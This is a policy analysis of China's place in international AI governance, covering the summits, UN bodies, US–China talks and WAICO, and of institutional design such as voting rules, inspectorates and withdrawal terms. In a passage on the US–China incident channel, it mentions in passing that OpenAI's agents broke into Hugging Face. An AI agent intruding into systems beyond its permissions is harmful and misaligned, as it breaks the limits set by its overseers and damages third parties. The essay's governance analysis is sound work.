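China will have its best opportunity to shape WAICO at the beginning. Once two more countries ratify, WAICO can start work with three members, and China and one ally could outvote the third. They could adopt the rules of procedure and the financial regulations, and perhaps fill the top posts, before most of the 38 had a vote. Later members would need a two-thirds majority to change these decisions. Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa could prevent this by ratifying quickly. If they were three of the six members at the first session, they could block any decision by voting together.

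## What has happened when China was included, and when it was left out?

WAICO has no track record yet, but governments have been trying to cooperate on AI since 2023, sometimes with China and sometimes without it. The groups without China have done more practical work on testing than those with it. But no group of governments, with or without China, has agreed to limit how powerful a model its companies may build. This suggests that China is not the main obstacle to strong rules.

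### Bletchley Park

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, invited China, which angered some members of his own party. Newspapers had recently reported the arrest of a researcher in Parliament on suspicion of spying for Beijing. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote that she was "deeply disturbed" by the invitation and asked him to withdraw it. She argued that Beijing sees AI as a means of state control, and that no reasonable person expected it to keep to anything agreed at such a summit. Sunak explained the invitation in a speech on 26 October, saying there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers.

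China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, who told the opening session that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI. Alibaba, Tencent and the Chinese Academy of Sciences also attended. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the European Union. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident, and promised to keep working together to understand the risks.

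On the second day Sunak met a smaller group of governments, all of them American allies or partners, and the heads of the main Western AI companies. They agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release. China had helped to describe the danger the day before, but it took no part in this agreement to test for it.

Truss's prediction is hard to test because the declaration contained almost no commitments that China could break. Sunak's decision did Britain little harm for the same reason. The summit's most useful product was probably the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with advisers nominated by some 30 countries, including China. The report gives Washington and Beijing some common evidence about the danger, though it can't restrain developers.

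### Who signed at the later summits

Three more summits followed, in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. China attended all of them:

| Statement | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, 2025 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed |

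The Seoul ministers promised to work out thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe, which was more specific than anything at Bletchley. In Paris the French hosts gave more attention to inclusion, jobs and the environment. Britain complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and said too little about national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, told delegates that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", and warned them against partnerships with authoritarian governments. China, Britain and the United States all signed again in New Delhi, but the declaration relied on voluntary projects.

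At the Seoul summit, the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai, went further than its government. It joined 15 other developers in promising to publish a plan for handling severe risks, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Zhipu missed the deadline for publishing its plan, as did several other signatories. In December 2024, however, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed similar commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry association. The similarity suggests that ideas from the summits reached Chinese companies, although K3's weak safeguards suggest that those ideas had limited influence.

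### The United Nations panel and dialogue

China is a UN member, so it doesn't need an invitation to take part in the UN's work on AI. The General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025 without a vote. When it appointed the panel's 40 members the following February, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Lauren Lovelace, an American diplomat, called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate.

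The United States still attended the dialogue's first session in Geneva in July 2026, but sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, rather than a senior official. According to Tanner and colleagues, Strickland spoke mainly about economic growth, wider use of AI and protecting liberty. The European Commission's representative asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

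Tanner and colleagues also summarise a private discussion among AI policy specialists about the session. Several thought the session had gone fairly well, and some saw it as the first real chance for developing countries to shape global AI governance. Others had found it abstract. The General Assembly has authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027, and the delegates will write nothing that binds developers before then. The panel estimated that the software tasks AI agents can handle are doubling in size every four to seven months. If that continues, they will grow roughly three- to sixfold in the ten months between the two sessions.

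China did make one practical offer that week. At a separate UN summit in Geneva, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, asked organisations around the world to pool their methods and resources for evaluating models. Western safety institutes already do this among themselves. If they accepted, they would see more closely how Chinese testers work without giving China a vote.

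### What American officials oppose

The Trump administration objects to global governance of AI in general, not only to China's involvement. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". Five months later, in New Delhi, he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that bureaucracies would slow the technology down and keep people from its benefits, an objection that would apply equally to a regulator made up entirely of democracies.

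US domestic policy is consistent with this. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that lets developers give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. Tanner and colleagues point out that the scheme is voluntary, that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, and that it doesn't specify what officials should do with the 30 days beyond deciding which models it covers. If the US government won't require its own companies to get a licence, it is very unlikely to let an international body do so.

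Trump's position changed during the autumn. On 24 September, hours before receiving Xi Jinping at the White House, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Naharnet, *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026). Xi then urged safeguards to keep AI under human control (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026), so Trump seems to have been wrong about China's position. Five days later, he said he didn't want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). By November he favoured "minimum guardrails".

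Other governments have kept trying to find a forum that both the United States and China will accept. The G20, a group of large economies, is an obvious candidate because both already belong to it. Its innovation ministers issued a statement on 2 September 2026, under the US presidency and with China taking part. Britain takes over the presidency in 2027 and wants the group to adopt a "Manchester Compact", as the UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Disclosure and independent checks would be worth much more than another declaration, but they are also the parts that Washington and Beijing are most likely to weaken.

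### Washington and Beijing talk directly

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and published no joint result. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Trump's officials restarted AI talks with China at the Beijing summit in May 2026. At a September meeting in New York, they picked up where they had "left off in Beijing", as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put it (Mueller, 2026, *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*). China's commerce ministry called the New York meeting the "first dialogue" on AI, but it meant the first within the two countries' regular trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

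An advantage of putting AI into the trade talks is that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng have direct access to their presidents, which most AI safety officials lack. But a dispute over tariffs or chips can easily push safety off the agenda. When the two men held a video call on 6 November, the Chinese summary recorded "serious concern" about American trade restrictions and did not mention AI (Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026)). Ten days later the United States tightened its chip controls again.

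At the Washington summit at the end of September, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, as Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported. The White House announced that the two sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and named the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. The Chinese government published nearly the same text but called the talks the AI Dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions.

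The difference in names is harmless, but the two governments will need to agree on terms that are harder to settle. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Suppose an American AI agent broke into a Chinese bank, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Within hours, officials in Washington would have to decide whether to admit it, and officials in Beijing would have to decide whether to believe it was an accident.

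A phone line between two capitals also works only if someone answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister declined to take a call from his American counterpart. In *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argue that the two governments need to talk regularly before a crisis. If they held the dialogue every few months, the officials on each end of the line would at least know each other.

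#### Did the November round take place?

Both governments had promised another round of the dialogue for November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent expected on 11 November that it would take place in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi were about to meet, and would cover testing methods and a direct alert channel for serious incidents. The presidents met there on 19 November, but neither government's account of their meeting mentions a separate session of the dialogue, and it is unclear whether one took place.

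The presidents did discuss AI themselves. Trump told NBC they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but "didn't get into the definition", as quoted in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent told CNBC that both leaders had agreed that a human must be involved before any major military operation, and that AI should not be autonomous in such cases (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

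The Chinese account is vaguer and contains no military pledge. According to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and always keep it under human control. The new promise would cover far more than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, including drones and missile defences. But both governments published the 2024 agreement, while the new promise so far depends on an American minister's description of a private conversation. Without a common text, the two armies could easily disagree about what counts as "major" or "involved", since even an officer who approves a list of a thousand targets in ten minutes is involved in some sense.

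China has not treated these talks as a replacement for a wider body. In September a foreign ministry spokesman, asked whether the bilateral dialogue would be enough for global governance, said the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In October Foreign Minister Wang Yi suggested that the two countries discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)). Smaller countries may object to two governments writing rules for everyone, even if the UN approves the text afterwards.

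### Testing without China

The safety institutes formed their network at a meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China was not a member, and three months later Chinese experts launched CnAISDA as their own counterpart.

The network's members soon tested a model together, which none of the summits had done. American, British and Singaporean specialists led a trial on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. They checked its general knowledge, its tendency to make things up when summarising a text, and its performance in several languages. Institutes that ran supposedly identical tests could get different scores because of small differences in how they had set up the model. This matters because a government can't enforce a safety threshold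 if the result depends on who runs the test. In 2025 the members tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of private data and hacking.

Leaving China out probably made cooperation within the network easier. Engineers could share unfinished methods without asking whether they were training a rival's engineers, and nobody had to negotiate over tests for political content. But the network cannot compel companies to do anything. In December 2025 its members dropped "safety" from its name and made it a network for AI measurement, evaluation and science. The change suits the American government, which dislikes talk of safety regulation.

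Western institutes can also test some Chinese models without China's permission, as Britain and the United States did with Kimi K3, but only after the developer has released the weights. To test a Chinese model before its release, they would need an agreement with its developer or with Beijing.

### Pax Silica and the pressure to choose

Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on AI and its supply chain, began in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. Its main concern is access to chips, minerals and other supplies that China could cut off. At a second summit in Washington in June 2026, ten more partners joined, including Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina and the European Union, bringing the total to 24. The State Department also offered grants of $1 million to $50 million. Officials plan to start with a pilot project in Panama's ports, where a digital system would record the origin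 of chips and minerals and speed them through customs. These records could later help inspectors count advanced chips, though they would not cover chips that Huawei makes and sells inside China.

At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement on AI opportunity, which Tanner and colleagues describe as a "pro-growth approach". Without China, these governments promoted faster adoption of AI, as the American government wanted, instead of tightening safety rules.

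In August Reuters reported a draft State Department letter that would tell partner countries to choose between the American and Chinese camps. It is unclear whether the department ever sent the letter, so it may reflect only what some officials wanted. The timing was awkward for Kazakhstan, which had joined Pax Silica in June and signed WAICO's founding agreement three weeks later.

Kazakhstan's memberships in Pax Silica and WAICO conflict less than they appear to. The country has minerals that American manufacturers want and a long border with China, and its governments have tried for decades to stay on good terms with Washington, Beijing and Moscow. Pax Silica offers it investment and a place in supply chains, while WAICO offers training and perhaps a regional office. Kazakhstan has no frontier AI model, and neither group asks it to restrict one.

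If Washington forced a choice, Kazakhstan might well stay with its neighbour, and Pax Silica would lose a supplier of minerals by trying to deprive WAICO of one of its 38 votes. The threat would work better against a country that needs American chips and has little to do with China. The letter is easier to justify where sensitive technology is involved, because a government in both camps could pass hardware or information from one to the other. But export licences can deal with that risk without making anyone leave a training programme.

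### What each approach has produced

The results so far are modest on both sides:

| Track | China's place | Main practical result | Joint model testing | Binding limits on frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summits from Bletchley to New Delhi | Participant | Shared scientific report, voluntary company promises | Only in a smaller group without China | None |
| UN panel and dialogue | Full member | Global scientific assessment | None | None |
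| US–China talks | One of two parties | Agreement to set up an incident channel | Proposed as an exchange of methods | None |
| Network of institutes | Outside | Comparable tests | Several exercises | None |
| Pax Silica | Outside | Supply-chain projects | None | None |

Binding AI rules exist without China. The EU, for example, can fine companies under its AI Act. But even governments with similar political systems have not agreed to limit computing power or to let an international inspector stop a training run. China had no vote in those decisions, so it can't be the reason.

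The incident channel is perhaps the clearest benefit of including China, because even a perfect reporting system between Britain and Japan wouldn't cover an accident in Hangzhou. For testing, the evidence favours starting without China, at least while the institutes are still learning how to get repeatable results.

### Why the comparison is unfair

Governments tend to invite China when a subject is general enough to be safe, and to leave it out when the work requires them to share something valuable. Safe subjects attract wide membership and produce vague texts whether or not China takes part, so the weakness of the agreements that include China does not show that China weakened them.

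A made-up example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose governments start ten projects on general principles and ten on technical cooperation. Each general project has a 10 per cent chance of producing something practical and each technical project has a 60 per cent chance, whether or not China takes part. If organisers invite China to eight of the general projects and two of the technical ones, they should expect two practical results from the ten projects with China and five from the ten without it. Leaving China out would appear to make success two and a half times as likely, although it makes no difference in this example.

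Bletchley comes closest to a controlled comparison, because the same host worked with and without China in the same week. But the subjects differed, since the group with China described risks and the group without it planned tests. Sunak didn't try to get a testing agreement with China present, so we don't know whether he would have failed.

American policy also changed during this period. The United States supported the summits and the network of institutes until January 2025, then turned against global governance while starting its own talks with Beijing. Comparing 2023 with 2026 therefore mixes the effect of China's membership with the effect of a new American president. The United States declined to sign the Paris statement for reasons that had little to do with China's signature, and Kratsios would have opposed the UN panel even if it had no Chinese members.

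A better comparison would be between talks on the same subject with and without China. Incident reporting may soon allow one. The G7 leaders discussed it at Évian in June without China, and the United States and China took it up directly in September. Neither group has yet published rules on what its members must report. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could at least decide what counts as an incident.

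## Could the design of the body answer the objections?

Governments have so far had to choose between large groups that agree on very little and small groups that get practical work done. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, call this the dilemma of breadth and depth. The states that a strict rule would burden most are the most likely to stay out. In the 2015 Paris climate agreement, for example, negotiators kept the legal obligations light for every country so that the American president could join without asking the Senate, but the United States left anyway. Negotiators could easily weaken an AI treaty in the same way for the United States, before making any concessions to China.

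### Starting with the keenest members

*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) argues that the order in which states join can ease this dilemma. States that want little cooperation will vote for weak rules if they help to found an organisation. If the states that want the most cooperation found it and admit the others later, the newcomers have to accept the existing rules.

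Suppose seven states want AI testing standards of 2, 3, 3, 4, 8, 8 and 9 on a ten-point scale of strictness. If all seven found the body and decide by simple majority, they set the standard at 4, the middle state's preference. If the three strictest states found it alone, they set the standard at 8. The other four can join later, but if changing the standard requires two-thirds of the votes, they are one vote short of the five needed to lower it, so it stays at 8.

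The founders must have something to offer the four latecomers for joining, such as chips or test results. They must also be able to tolerate a delay. A trade bloc can prosper for years without its neighbours, but while China stayed outside an AI body, Chinese developers would keep releasing models.

Bringing China in later can take decades, as it did at the IAEA. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the agency's board, reports that the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia wanted to invite Beijing to the founding conference when governments were planning it in 1956. China's seat went to the government in Taiwan instead. Beijing tested its first atomic bomb in 1964 but did not join the agency until 1984.

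### One body or several?

A single central body saves small countries from sending diplomats to a dozen forums, and it can stop organisations from working against each other. As an example of such a conflict, Cihon and colleagues describe how the treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged companies to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases.

Central bodies are slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 per cent cut in tariffs. The trade round that began in 1986 took 91 months to reach a 38 per cent cut among 125 parties. Centralisation also means that lobbyists and ambitious governments have only one body to influence, although a state with many diplomats can dominate a system of separate bodies too. Cihon and colleagues think the worst outcome would be a badly designed central body that hindered better ones.

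The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal* describes 2025 as the year when the ideal of global coherence gave way to separate national rules. Fragmentation has one advantage in dealing with China, because governments could exchange accident reports with Beijing in one institution and develop test methods without it in another, without having to settle China's place in everything at once.

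### A seat on the board

Under the IAEA's statute, all members meet once a year in a General Conference, and a Board of 35 governs in between. The outgoing Board picks 13 of the next Board's members for their nuclear technology. It chooses the ten most advanced countries in the world, plus the most advanced country in any of the eight regions not represented among those ten. The General Conference elects the other 22, mostly by region, for two years. Each Board member has one vote, and none has a veto. Most decisions need a simple majority, but budget decisions need a two-thirds majority.

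The United States and China keep their seats on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency for as long as they remain leading nuclear powers. To make room for China, the agency's members agreed in 1984 to add a seat for one additional advanced country. An AI board built this way could guarantee both rivals a seat while giving each only one vote in 35.

Countries without the technology have long objected to this system. In 1956 India's delegate warned that domination by a few industrial states would create "a colonial situation" in the atomic age. Since 2015 Iran has complained about the Board's "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership". Kenya or Bangladesh could make the same complaint about an AI board, and they would be more credible than Iran.

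The Board is also very hard to change. In 1999 the members voted to enlarge it to 43 seats, but the change takes effect only when two-thirds of them have formally accepted it. Mayhew reports that 68 had done so by 2025. The number required had risen from 96 in 2007 to 120 because new countries kept joining the agency.

The founders of an AI body might not be able to correct their mistakes later, and AI changes faster than nuclear reactors do. LawAI's *Architectures of Global AI Governance* warns that many approaches will prove too static. One remedy is a sunset clause, under which the agreement on who sits on the board would expire after, say, five years unless the members renewed it. The members would then have to renegotiate, but if the talks failed, the body could be left without a board.

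### What inspectors can take away

The IAEA's staff may not take instructions from any government or disclose industrial secrets. The agency's standard inspection agreement, from the early 1970s, also lets a state insist that inspectors study sensitive designs on its own premises, so that no copy leaves the building. The state can also object to particular inspectors.

An AI agency could use the same rules to keep rivals out of each other's laboratories. Swiss and Brazilian inspectors might examine a training run at Anthropic and tell Beijing only whether it was within the agreed limit, so Chinese officials would learn very little about how the company trains its models. This would be much safer than having American and Chinese inspectors read files from each other's companies. But the agency would need inspectors who understand frontier training and won't leave within a year to work for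 a developer such as Huawei or Google.

A state's right to object to inspectors is easy to abuse. In September 2023 Iran barred about a third of the International Atomic Energy Agency's most experienced inspectors assigned to the country.

A bigger problem with the precedent is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't oblige the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to accept inspections. The United States and China are two of the five, and they voluntarily open some civil sites but no others. The IAEA has therefore spent most of its effort checking other countries, while an AI agency would most need to check these two. When the IAEA finds a breach, its Board reports it to the UN Security Council, where both countries have a veto.

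### A majority in each of two groups

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has a voting rule meant to stop rich and poor countries from dictating to each other. Its members can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The new limit binds all members, including those who voted against it. The original rule counted how much of the chemicals each country used, which favoured rich countries. In 1990 the members changed the rule and created a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. In practice the members have decided by consensus, though they all know how a vote would go.

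This rule can be applied to the imaginary body of 100 members in which 30 always vote together, counting their leader. Put the ten states that build frontier models or make the chips for them in one group, and the other 90 in a second. Suppose the leader's bloc has two votes among the producers and 28 among the rest. If everyone votes, the leader needs these additional votes:

| Rule | To pass a decision | To block a decision |
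|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of all members | Any 37 | Any 4 |
| A majority in each group | 4 producers and 18 others | 3 producers or 17 others |
| Two-thirds of all members and a majority in each group | 37, including at least 4 producers | Any 4, or 3 producers |

If China led a bloc of two of the ten producers and all 90 other countries, it would have 92 of the 100 votes and still lose, because the other eight producers would oppose it. The rule also stops the producers from imposing a decision on everyone else, since they would need the votes of 46 of the other 90 countries.

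But any five producers can block any proposal. If the United States and four allies opposed a limit on large training runs, the limit would fail even if the other 95 members wanted it. The countries that would have to obey the limits might join mainly because the two-group rule protects them, but that protection is also the main reason the limits might never pass.

A simple majority in each group looks better than the full Montreal rule for preventing capture. The leader still has to win over half of the other producers to take control. Obstruction would take three producers or 17 other states, whereas under a two-thirds rule any four states are enough. If most of the producers are American allies, China would find it much harder to recruit three of them than four states from anywhere in the world.

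Members would also have to agree on which countries belong in each group. China still counts as a developing country under the Montreal Protocol. If it sat with the 90 in an AI body, it would be among friendly countries, and the United States would dominate the producers' group. A measurable test, such as the amount of computing power in a country, would put China with the producers.

### Votes by weight

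At the IMF, a country's votes depend mainly on its quota, the money it commits to the fund. A formula based on the size and openness of the country's economy guides the quota, but governments have to agree on any change. China has about 6 per cent of the votes, far less than its share of the world economy. Governments agreed to an increase in 2010, but it took effect only in 2016 because the US Congress held it up. Beijing could cite the delay when it founded its own development bank.

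An AI body might weight votes by computing power. On the UN panel's figures for large AI supercomputers, the United States would have about 75 per cent of the votes, China 15 and everyone else 10. The United States could then win any simple-majority vote alone. If decisions needed 80 per cent, the United States would have a veto and could outvote China with half of everyone else's votes. If they needed 90 per cent, China would have a veto too. Weighting by compute would also reward governments for buying more chips, which conflicts with the body's purpose of calming the AI race.

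### Money, location and purpose

IAEA members pay compulsory dues based on the principles the UN uses for its own budget. For 2025 to 2027, the United States owes 22 per cent of the UN's regular budget and China 20 per cent. If an AI agency used the same scale, either country could badly damage it by refusing to pay. An IAEA member loses its vote once it owes two years' dues, but that penalty would come too late for an agency that has to pay engineers every month. The founders could cap each member's share at 10 per cent, keep a year's spending in reserve, and fund the inspectors with a small charge on every advanced chip. A $40 charge on five million chips a year would raise $200 million annually.

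The IAEA is based in Vienna, in neutral Austria. An AI body could be based there too, or in Singapore, which tests models with the Western institutes and has close ties with Beijing. Bennett School (2026) argues that governments gain influence by hosting the places where others meet, and gives the South-East Asian group ASEAN as an example. Any host would therefore gain some influence, but Austria has much less reason than China or the United States to steer the work towards its own AI companies.

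A narrow mandate would help with the objection about political values. The IAEA's inspectors look for missing nuclear material, and they treat eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. They don't assess press freedom in the countries they inspect. An AI inspectorate could likewise confine itself to severe risks that it can measure, such as help with biological weapons, automated hacking and escape from human control. It would then have no say over censorship or facial recognition.

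A poor country gets little from a body that only inspects laboratories in California and Hangzhou. In *Moving beyond competition*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding recommend cooperation in farming, health, education, the environment and cybersecurity, where they see clear benefits and fewer security worries. Most of that would be easier to agree on, but much of it would duplicate the Shanghai organisation's work and none of it would check a dangerous training run. The IAEA both helps members use nuclear technology and checks that they don't misuse it. An AI agency could do the same if it kept separate budgets for the two jobs, so that a donor to the training programme gained no influence over the inspectors.

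### Getting in and getting out

China has accepted entry on special terms before. When it joined the WTO in 2001, it agreed that for twelve years other members could restrict sudden surges of Chinese goods under easier conditions than the normal rules require.

An AI body could admit China in steps. China might first exchange accident reports, then register its advanced chips, then open its data centres, and only then vote on test standards. At each step it would receive only the kind of information it had itself provided. If it stopped after the first step, it would have learned about some American accidents and little else. The United States would have to take the same steps, because China would probably refuse to start otherwise.

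The founders must also decide which countries have to ratify the charter before it takes effect. The IAEA's statute required 18 ratifications, including three from a list of five nuclear countries, so neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could block it alone. The 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty requires ratification by all of 44 named states, including the United States and China, and is still not in force after thirty years. If an AI charter requires both the United States and China to ratify, each can be sure it won't be bound without the other, but either can prevent the body from starting.

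Suspension is difficult too. The IAEA can suspend a persistent violator by a two-thirds vote of the General Conference, once the Board recommends it. Under the same rule, a leader with 30 votes in the 100-member body would need only four more to block its own suspension.

One solution is to reverse the vote, so that members must agree to stop a penalty or an inspection instead of agreeing to start it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a surprise inspection of another. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours, so 11 members can ensure it proceeds by not voting against it. In theory, this solves most of the problem of obstruction. But in the convention's first 25 years, no government asked for such an inspection, perhaps because none wanted to make the accusation.

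Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, no country could veto the return of UN sanctions. If a party complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions returned after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and a veto of that vote would bring them back. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, but China and Russia then refused to recognise the result.

The rules on leaving matter most to the side that fears the other will suddenly race ahead. A state can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. If Chinese developers are about six months behind, an AI treaty should probably require at least a year's notice, with inspections continuing until the last day. That wouldn't stop a government determined to leave, but it would give the others time to respond.

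### Three possible bodies

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives the most detailed version of **an allied core that China may join later**. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes an International AI Agency that would grow out of the network of safety institutes, set standards and eventually audit data centres. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, the counterpart to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, members would export the best AI chips only to states the agency had found compliant. The United States, its allies and the leading companies would also train frontier models together, in a partnership modelled on the F-35 fighter programme.

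Belfield sees an advantage in having every frontier country in the agency, since none could then undercut the others on safety. But American–Chinese hostility, Chinese anger over chip controls and Western fear of spying make an agency without China more likely. China would stay out of the joint project permanently because of the risk of theft. It could still take part in the chip agreement, under which a state that passed inspection could buy chips that it can't legally buy now. Belfield also suggests that the allies could show a rival edited risk assessments from their joint project, to reassure it that they were not preparing a surprise attack.

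This is a clever use of the American lead, and it fits the advice to start with the keenest members, but it depends on the chips staying scarce. Belfield argues that companies cannot stockpile chips for long because each generation soon becomes outdated, and that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies. Belfield concedes that the plans would be much less compelling if better algorithms or more dispersed training made huge clusters unnecessary. If Chinese chips catch up by 2028, the offer will lose much of its appeal just as the agency starts work. China would also have to trust a group of American allies to judge its compliance fairly.

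The second design is **an agreement between the United States and China that other countries can join**, as in the draft treaty of November 2025. The Non-Proliferation Treaty began similarly. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva. Countries without nuclear weapons then won promises of civil nuclear technology and disarmament talks, and the treaty opened for signature in July 1968. China and France joined in 1992, but India has never joined.

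This design is the only one of the three certain to cover both leading AI countries from the start, and two parties can negotiate faster than a hundred. But European and Asian allies would have to accept limits they had little part in writing, and neither rival could outvote the other. If relations broke down over Taiwan, the arrangement might collapse too.

The third design is **a universal body with a separate technical inspectorate**. All states would debate general principles in an assembly, while a professional staff under a director from a third country inspected laboratories and chips. The assembly could replace the director at the end of a fixed term but could not cancel an inspection. China could win assembly votes on wording, as it has at the UN, without affecting inspections. Universal membership would also give developing countries a say. This body would be the slowest of the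 three to set up, and the assembly would be tempted to widen the inspectors' mandate every year.

| Design | A rival gains, learns or cheats | The rules become hollow or illiberal | China takes control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allied core, China later | Protects secrets, but leaves Chinese developers unrestrained until China joins | Democracies write the rules, and China may reject them | Very unlikely; American control is likelier |
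| US–China agreement, then others | Restrains both, if they can check each other | Fairly easy to confine to severe risks | Neither can take over, but either can stall |
| Universal body with an inspectorate | Third-country inspectors protect secrets; slow to start | Assembly texts will be vague; technical tests need not be | Possible in the assembly, harder in the inspectorate |

### Would Beijing and Washington join?

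China joined the IMF, the IAEA and the WTO under rules it had not written, although the IMF is based in Washington and the IAEA was created largely on American initiative. So it does not always object to American designs for international bodies. But it was much poorer when it joined, and it got loans, technology or markets in return. It now has its own organisation in Shanghai, and American officials who want cooperation on safety generally intend to keep the controls on chip exports.

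The Chinese government's public statements suggest it would prefer the UN to a US-led body. It opposed exclusive groups in its 2023 initiative, and in September its foreign ministry again called the UN the main channel for AI governance. Chinese scientists have said similar things. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the Security Council in July 2023 that the UN must have the central role.

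Other Chinese experts care more about what the body does. In September 2024 Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and other Chinese and Western experts met in Venice and called for an international body to bring national safety authorities together. They wanted it to ensure that states registered advanced models and set "tripwires", warning signs that would trigger action. Yao and Xue have influence in Beijing but don't speak for the government, and the group's statement didn't specify who should lead the body. The statement is evidence that some senior Chinese experts would support such a body, but not that they would accept an American chair.

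The United States might be even harder to persuade. Michael Kratsios totally rejected global AI governance, whoever led it. Trump's later support for "minimum guardrails" leaves room for an agreement, but a treaty would need 67 votes in the Senate, and many senators would see a Chinese seat as reason enough to vote no. An executive agreement would not need a Senate vote, but the next president could easily cancel it.

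The United States has been more flexible in practice than these statements suggest. No American has headed the IAEA since 1961. In 2005 the Bush administration opposed a third term for the agency's Egyptian director, Mohamed ElBaradei. It found almost no support but stayed in the agency. The United States had a secure seat on the Board, paid a large share of the budget and valued inspections of other countries.

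"Leading" an AI body could mean chairing it, holding most of the votes or writing the tests. The United States could give up the chair and the majority of votes and still have the most experienced testers and most of the computing power. China could more easily explain joining a body based in Vienna with a Brazilian director, for example, than one that OpenAI had advertised as American-led.

### What no design can remove

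Inspectors from third countries can keep most secrets, but a report that a rival's training run stayed within the limit still reveals something about how that rival works. A government that expects a small lead to bring lasting dominance may not accept even that much disclosure. Inspectors also cannot guarantee that they will find an undeclared military project.

A narrow mandate prevents members from helping with repression, but it doesn't answer the objection that democracies should not give China's government a seat at all. Anyone who holds that view will have to weigh it against the accidents that a body without China would never hear about.

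Good rules can do more to prevent capture than to answer the other objections, because the founders set the voting thresholds, the budget and the terms of office. Rules can't make governments send competent people or stay after losing a vote. If the United States left, the producers' group in the 100-member body would shrink to nine, and China would need three more of the group's members, instead of four, to control its majority.
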